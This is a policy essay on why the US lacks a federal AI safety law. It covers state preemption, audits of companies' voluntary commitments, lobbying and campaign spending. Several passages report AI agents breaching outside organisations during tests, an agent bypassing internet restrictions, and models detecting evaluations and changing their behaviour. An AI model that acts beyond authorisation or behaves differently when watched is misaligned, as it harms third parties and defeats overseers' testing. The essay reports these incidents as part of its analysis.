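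Trahan's office presented this as a much narrower clause than the one in June and noted that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the draft, now supported the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation still had three objections:

- **Timing:** the block on state laws would take effect at once, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop.
- **Scope:** loose drafting might displace laws that protect patients and consumers from AI, not just laws about catastrophes.
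- **Duration:** the preemption no longer had an expiry date.

The bill's text supports the first two. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so states could lose the power to enforce their own versions before the federal duty began. The clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't limited to frontier models or catastrophic harm. A court might read it narrowly because of the examples that follow, such as stolen model weights, but a company could argue for the broader meaning.

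On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would turn Section 9(b) into floor preemption, overriding only state laws less protective than the federal one. The revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might advance the bill without him. By late November, she had not released the full text.

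A federal floor removes most of what companies stood to gain from preemption. It displaces only weaker state laws, which a developer that complies with the federal law will usually satisfy already, and leaves stricter ones in force. A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. A state might demand faster incident reports but weaker audits, and the summary leaves courts or officials to work out how to compare that law with the federal one.

 
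Broadband Breakfast listed the question of who would decide among those still open at the end of November.

### One national standard, or none?

Supporters of preemption plainly expected states to pass binding laws. This is evidence against the broadest form of the forecast, that no legislature would pass a binding AI safety law. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because most of the state laws they complained about had nothing to do with frontier safety. Expecting state laws was also compatible with the original advice, as Hagemann's request for preemption on driverless cars shows.

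Whether supporters of blocking state laws wanted one standard or none depends on the proposal. The 2025 moratorium contained no safety duties for developers, and neither did the White House's letter on HB 286. Blocking state laws would have removed the industry's main reason to want a federal one. A defender could say that the moratorium would have given Congress time to write a national law, but ten years is a long time to wait. The case for a single standard is much stronger for the 2026 House bills, which would have put stricter requirements on the largest developers than HB 286.

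Obernolte supported the moratorium in 2025, according to LawAI, but a year later he was sponsoring legislation that included fines, audits and emergency powers. He may have become more worried about the technology, but he also needed Democratic votes, and Democrats would not give up state laws without getting something in return. State legislation thus made a federal safety law more likely, because it gave companies and their allies a reason to bargain for one.

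Supporters of preemption, including Leamer, CCIA and Obernolte, publicly argued mainly from compliance costs, innovation and competition with China. If they believed that companies already had severe risks under control, they could naturally have added that state safety laws were unnecessary, but this was not their main argument. A few public statements are not enough to establish what they believed, but these statements give the causal claim little support.

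The dispute over preemption is another possible reason there is no federal statute. Members of Congress can agree that self-regulation is not enough and still pass nothing because they disagree about state laws. By late 2026, Trahan and Obernolte both wanted binding duties on frontier developers, and they appeared to disagree mainly about whether states could go further. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, who was about to join the House Democratic leadership, had told Bloomberg Government he would reject a federal ceiling.

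## Audits of whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments

Companies may already have had severe risks under control, though lawmakers who opposed AI safety bills rarely argued this. The most direct evidence is the companies' record of keeping their public safety promises.

### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced the first set of commitments, made by seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated content,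 publish what their systems could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments applied immediately but set no deadlines for specific steps. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built one could keep its commitments without doing anything. The September 2023 version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

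Neither the companies nor the White House presented the commitments as a permanent substitute for law. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). On the day it announced the commitments, the White House also said it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation.

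Sixteen companies signed the second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included nine that had signed the White House list or would soon be covered by it, along with xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations joined later.

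The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. According to AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company that could not keep the risks below those thresholds would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

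That promise is much stronger than anything in the White House commitments. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the text allowed a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company explained the changes publicly.

There was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

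### A score for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, based on the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company stores weights in a secure environment, runs a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to employees who need it.

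A company earned a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it met an indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed.

The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The averages differed widely between commitments:

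| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give two scores for the security of model weights because Palantir gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Security of model weights is the weakest area under either score. Labeling has the highest score, but it is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models earned the points automatically. Without labeling, the overall average falls to about 47%.

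Red-teaming matters most for severe risks. Only seven of the 16 companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of danger the commitment lists. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

However, an average over all 16 companies is a poor measure of frontier safety, since several of them don't build frontier AI models. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. The six companies' score is fairly good, and it is more relevant to the sufficiency claim. But even these companies, which were best able to meet the indicators, lacked public evidence for about a quarter of them on average.

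### What the score leaves out

The study measures disclosure rather than compliance. Except on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Silence is easiest to justify on security, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. The security score, the lowest in the study, is therefore the weakest evidence of what companies actually did.

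Other errors probably made some scores too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also relied on the companies' own documents, so a false claim could have earned a point.

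The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the decisions, but two people assigning points at random at the study's overall rate would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, such as a general promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. Such wording also makes it easy for a company to decide that it has kept a promise, since even careful researchers often disagree about whether it has.

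Meta considered its promise to share information met because it had published material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards program for finding security flaws but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic was more helpful and published a page matching each of its commitments to what it had done.

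An auditor with access to internal records could have found out whether companies had done work they didn't document publicly. The White House didn't appoint one or ask the companies for a progress report. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not check most of the commitments, but only moderate evidence that companies broke them.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it committed each company to publishing a framework by February 2025. By March, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found nine policies beyond those in its earlier analysis, and similar documents from IBM and Samsung. Most of the original signatories had therefore published something around the deadline.

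That is a success for a voluntary pledge, but the exceptions are serious. xAI published a draft on time but then missed its own May deadline for a final version, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They faced no penalty for this.

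The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, publishes an index of nine leading developers. Seven outside experts graded the developers from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
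|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba had no frameworks, but they avoided an F because the reviewers gave them some credit for dedicated safety teams. Signing the pledge did not guarantee a better grade, since Mistral signed it and did worse than Alibaba, which had not.

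Anthropic and Meta described their published frameworks as substantially implemented, but the Future of Life Institute listed implementation as still in progress at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

### How good the frameworks are

The main complaint about the frameworks is that they rarely commit a company to a decision that outsiders could predict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve developers, concludes that vague commitments make it difficult to judge whether companies have kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying what their competitors already do.

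The index's reviewers had similar objections. Few frameworks set numerical thresholds, so it was unclear what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership could override the internal group that advises on safety. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind had the power to halt a release without the executives' agreement.

They were more positive about testing. OpenAI had the broadest range of risk assessments and worked with various outside testers, while Anthropic did strong tests of whether its models could deceive people or do AI research by themselves. Both companies and Google DeepMind earned a C+ for risk assessment. These companies do far more testing than American law required at the end of 2025, which is probably the index's best evidence for self-governance.

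The tests still had gaps. None of the nine companies had run controlled trials to measure how much the models in the index would help a person do serious harm. Hardly any had genuinely independent experts check their evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that some external testing finished only after employees were already using the model widely within the company. That is late for a model that might escape control or steal its own weights, since it could do either during internal use.

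A more basic problem with relying on tests is that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes. A company could then honestly publish every result and still give the public a misleading picture. Government inspectors would face the same problem, so it is a reason for less confidence in any safety regime based mainly on testing, not just voluntary ones.

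### How the companies answered

Mistral disputed its last-place ranking. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that customers can download its models and add the safety controls their uses require. It also warned against letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. In a statement to AFP, published in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, it said the index did not suit its way of developing AI.

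Mistral failed to publish the framework it had promised at Seoul, although Meta published one while it was still releasing open models. Mistral is right that some safeguards make little sense for a model that anyone can change, but that doesn't explain why it failed to publish a framework. A developer that can't withdraw a model after release has more reason to set its risk thresholds beforehand.

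Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, was encouraged that more than half of the companies answered, because there had been little interest at first.

The index has other weaknesses. Axios cautions that several panel members share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Each reviewer could also decide how to weight the indicators, and the institute could not verify the companies' claims. More importantly, companies lose marks on military work and on plans for controlling superhuman AI, though most of them never promised much about either. The index is therefore not an audit of promises, and a company could get a C even if it kept every commitment it made.

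The overall grades are therefore weak evidence of broken promises. The finding that Mistral and Z.ai published no framework is much stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions.

### Late reports and disputed scope

The companies that signed the White House commitments had also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety document until weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

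OpenAI's explanation was reasonable, since the model was not its most capable. Google's was weaker, because people outside the company were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each company decided for itself whether its promise applied. A law can leave the same terms undefined, but a regulator or court can then reject the company's interpretation.

Information sharing was even harder to check. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in 2025 to warn one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that they had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what. Asked in the institute's survey about notifying governments, OpenAI replied that it had no written requirement to inform any external body.

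### The retreat from the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in 2023. Its main appeal was a promise that if a model became too dangerous for Anthropic's existing safeguards, the company would pause until the safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

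The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

A company has a serious argument for making a pause depend on what its rivals do. If the most careful developer stops and a less careful one takes the lead, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer will have lost its influence over the industry. But this argument weakens the claim that voluntary commitments are sufficient, because it implies that a company can't control the risk by itself without falling behind its competitors. That is the usual reason for wanting a rule that binds everyone.

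It is less clear whether the four companies broke their commitments. The Seoul text said that a company must not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and it made no exception for competitors. On that reading, a conditional pause is weaker than what the companies signed. But the text also let them change their approach if they gave public reasons, and Anthropic's rewrite was public. Someone could argue that all four complied with the letter of the commitments. If so, the commitments allowed companies to remove the most important safeguard when it might be needed.

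### Incidents, pauses and an accord in 2026

The index's evidence ended in early June 2026, before two security incidents became public that July. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

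Nobody had authorized the agents to attack these targets. The incidents are stronger evidence than a low grade because outsiders were harmed and the two developers involved had the best grades. They also happened during safety-relevant testing, which the companies had promised to do. Testing a dangerous capability requires containment that can hold it, and the containment failed in these cases.

The companies' next actions are the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

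After another agent bypassed internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training that covered its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then shelved the planned October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

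These decisions were expensive, and no AI safety statute forced OpenAI to make them. They also went beyond what it had promised. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. OpenAI stopped without waiting for those conditions to be met. Its decisions are a counterexample to the view that, under self-regulation, no company would ever delay a valuable product for safety reasons.

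But the pauses came after the agents had attacked outsiders, and one pause followed a second failure at the same company. OpenAI also decided by itself what to pause and when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Another company with the same test results could have released the model. The episode suggests that self-regulation can respond to a visible accident, but gives much less reason to think it can prevent one. For the most severe risks, responding afterwards may be too late.

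Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

The outside auditor is a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which provided no way to check compliance. Rost uses a standard definition of accountability with three parts: outsiders can see what an organization does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. An auditor could provide much of the first and some of the second. The third is still missing, because a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law. The accord is also too recent to be evidence that self-regulation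 worked before the end of 2025.

### What the companies would have done anyway

Even if every company had kept every promise, that would not show that voluntary commitments were enough, because the companies may have behaved well for other reasons.

The companies may have done the same things without promising anything. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study published their models' capabilities, but a company has to do that anyway to attract customers. Work that costs money and brings in no sales, such as guarding against insider threats, would be the strongest sign that the commitments had an effect, but public evidence of such work was the scarcest. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to explain what they changed as a result.

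The other possibility is that the companies expected a law. In 2023 the White House announced the commitments and its plan for legislation in the same document. A company that expects a law has a reason to behave well even if it cares little about safety, either to make the law seem unnecessary or to be ready for it. Such laws existed by 2026. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were publishing fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Several of them had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

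The timing offers a rough test of whether the companies had been behaving well mainly because of the threat of federal regulation. That threat faded in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, and some commitments weakened afterwards. OpenAI added its exception for competitors' behavior in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause in February 2026. The companies kept and expanded the published frameworks that California's new law required, but weakened their promises to pause, which were still voluntary under that law.

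That pattern is suggestive, but competition is another good explanation. It became much fiercer over the same period, and when a rival is close behind, pausing sets a company back far more than publishing a document does. With only a handful of companies and so much changing at once, nobody can separate the two causes.

A defender of self-regulation might accept all this and reply that the threat of a law could be enough for a while, even if legislators never pass one. But companies will stop believing in a threat that legislators never carry out. And if good behavior depends on the threat, self-regulation is not sufficient in the sense the optimists of 2016 meant, because they thought companies could govern themselves without a legislator ready to step in.

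### How economists tested self-regulation in the chemical industry

Researchers have handled the same problem better in an older industry, chemicals. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association later created Responsible Care, a program that required members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety but did not punish those that fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program reduced pollution.

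Checking whether members had adopted the codes, or whether their pollution fell after they joined, would have been easy but would not have shown whether the program reduced pollution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members cut their toxic emissions by 30% over several years while similar companies outside the program cut theirs by 35%. The association could truthfully announce a large reduction, but there would be no reason to think the program caused it.

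King and Lenox therefore compared members with nonmembers using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American plants must report their emissions of certain chemicals whether or not the owner has joined any program. Because large plants emit more than small ones and some branches of the industry are dirtier than others, they estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business. They measured how far its reported emissions were above or below that estimate, then checked whether members improved faster than nonmembers.

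King and Lenox found no evidence that the program sped up its members' improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. One explanation is that a company with a bad record gains the most from a good label, especially if nobody will expel it for failing to change.

The study measured emissions, so it could have missed other benefits, such as better emergency planning. If nonmembers copied the members' methods, the comparison would also underestimate the program's effect. And one failed program doesn't prove that every voluntary program fails.

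The same test would be hard to run on AI companies. Nearly all the leading American developers have signed some voluntary commitment, so few similar companies are left for comparison. The gap between the Frontier Model Forum's members and the other White House signatories is weak evidence that membership helps, because it is a gap in published documents and was not measured before the companies joined. The Forum's members are also richer and build more advanced models, so they would probably have published more anyway. The worst harms from AI are also rare, so they can't be tracked every year as a chemical plant's emissions can.

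The biggest difference is the data. King and Lenox could test a voluntary program only because a law forced members and nonmembers to report the same figures. Researchers studying AI companies have had no comparable data and have had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. California now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, which could eventually give researchers a measure that doesn't depend on voluntary disclosure.

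## Lobbying, campaign money, opinion polls and other explanations for federal inaction

The companies' record was mixed, and few lawmakers gave it as a reason for not passing a law. At least five other explanations are possible. Congress may rarely legislate on technology of any kind. The industry may have used money and access to stop a law. Officials may have feared that rules would help China, especially after the change of president in 2025. Members of Congress may have disagreed about what to regulate and whether states should do it. Or voters may not have cared enough.

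Several of these explanations could be true at once. Timing helps distinguish them, because a cause that first appeared in 2025 can't explain why Congress passed nothing in 2023.

### Congress rarely legislates on technology

The Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 received more than 16,000 bills and enacted fewer than 300, or under 2%. AI bills became law at about the same rate in 2024. Many bills become law as parts of larger ones, so the figure makes Congress look less active than it is.

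If that is why there is no AI safety law, Congress should also have failed to legislate on issues where hardly anyone thinks companies regulate themselves well, such as online privacy. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53–2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have limited the personal data companies could collect. The bill never reached the House floor. Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker, objected that it would weaken California's protections, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

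In April 2024 Cantwell agreed on a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. House Republican leaders opposed it, and McMorris Rodgers canceled the committee's vote in June, shortly before it was due. Senior members of both parties had wanted a privacy law for years, but Congress didn't pass one, so inaction evidently doesn't mean that Congress believes companies have solved a problem.

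Congress also had little time for AI when interest in regulating it was new. In October 2023, House Republicans were struggling to elect a speaker and the government had just avoided a shutdown. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported "an overall sense that individual policy bills aren't going to move". Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy later said in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) that members were treating AI as a "bucket" for everything from jobs to children's safety, so there was "a lot of motion, but not always a lot of resolution".

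Gridlock explains only part of the inaction, because Congress sometimes legislates on technology. In April 2024 it required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. In July 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Members saw TikTok as a threat to national security, and much of the crypto industry wanted the stablecoin law. For most of this period, a frontier AI safety bill had neither a perceived national security threat nor comparable industry support behind it.

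### What companies spent on lobbying

If industry pressure stopped a law, the pressure should have come before the bill failed, and Congress should have tended to do what companies asked. Lobbyists must file regular public reports, so anyone can check the timing.

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles. The number was flat until 2022 and then rose quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both started lobbying in 2023, when OpenAI spent $380,000 (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, 2025) and Anthropic spent $210,000 (Washington Examiner, *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*).

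By 2025 each company was spending about $3 million a year on lobbying, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and Quartz (2026). The table's 2026 totals add half-year figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) to third-quarter figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). OpenAI's 2024 figure is an estimate based on its reported growth of about 70% in 2025.

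| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Share of all federal lobbyists | OpenAI's spending | Anthropic's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | $0.38 million | $0.21 million |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | About $1.7 million | – |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | Just under $3 million | $3.1 million |
| 2026, January to September | – | – | $3.75 million | $5.64 million |

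Older technology companies spent much more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta's total covers every issue it lobbies on, not just AI.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but they do not identify a bill that lobbyists stopped or a member of Congress who changed position. Their data support a narrower complaint, that lawmakers hear mostly from business. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings in 2025.

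The filings lack most of the information needed to support such a claim. A lobbyist who mentions AI once counts the same as one who works only on AI, and one who lobbies for data centers but writes "energy infrastructure" isn't counted. Companies report their total lobbying spending without dividing it by subject. They name the bills they discussed but don't have to state their position. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, a listed topic therefore shows neither support nor opposition.

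Lobbying totals are hard to compare. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two used the one in the lobbying statute.

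Not all of these lobbyists were working against regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. It also reports that one client, the recording industry's trade association, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year and wanted stronger protection from AI companies. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI companies lobbied as much to win government support as to deter regulation.

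Heavy spending doesn't guarantee success. According to Particle.news, ByteDance spent a record $10.4 million on lobbying in 2024, the year Congress passed the TikTok law.

A better account of influence would include more than spending. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve an industry instead of the public. Fifteen described agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider. Ten described influence over academic research. These channels are plausible, and most would not appear in a lobbying report. But the study collected expert opinion and did not measure how much these channels changed policy.

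### Campaign money on both sides

Large-scale campaign spending on AI came later than the lobbying. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state laws. The nonprofit can run these ads without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

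By late 2026, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). As far as campaign money is concerned, this contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action and told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

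The Public First network spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed. Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, since many of its candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI.

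The networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's frontier safety law. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future contributed $8 million to the campaign against him. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a House seat in November with Public First's help.

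The spending may have frightened some members of Congress, who would not want to be targeted as Bores was. But Leading the Future didn't exist until August 2025, so it can't have caused the inaction of the previous two years. The group also tends to support politicians who already agree with it. In 2026 it backed Representative Jay Obernolte and described its spending as support for "proven legislative champions" (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026)). Two months later he co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put binding duties on frontier developers.

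### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's public requests changed direction twice in less than four years, so readers can compare what the company wanted with what Congress did.

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*). He suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, along with internal and external tests before release (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described OpenAI's safety practices at length but did not offer them as a substitute for law, and he called it "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety".

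Three Democratic senators, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and a Republican, Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at Altman's hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Opposition from the best-known AI company was not what stopped Congress in 2023, even if, as a skeptic might say, Altman asked for licensing because he didn't expect to get it or because it would burden smaller rivals more.

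In a March 2025 submission for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2025), instead proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, and he gave SB 1047 as an example. He counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year. TechTarget reported that Google also wanted the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development".

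OpenAI changed its position again in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it asked California to add to the state's frontier safety law. On September 9 Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He wrote that AI systems' growing role in building new AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". He urged Congress to act before it adjourned and wanted states to keep legislating in the meantime.

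This is an unusually direct statement from a leading developer that self-regulation is not enough, though the company also had its own reasons to make it. Fortune (2026) reported an expert's view that stricter rules could shield OpenAI from competitors. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, and investors may prefer one predictable federal law. Lehane answered the charge about competitors by proposing that the rules apply only to a few well-resourced laboratories.

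OpenAI's position sometimes differed from that of its leaders. Lehane said the company had supported New York's frontier safety law. But Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, according to HR NEWS, and the group spent heavily to defeat the law's author. Brockman was spending his own money, but a member of Congress could reasonably have wondered which message to believe.

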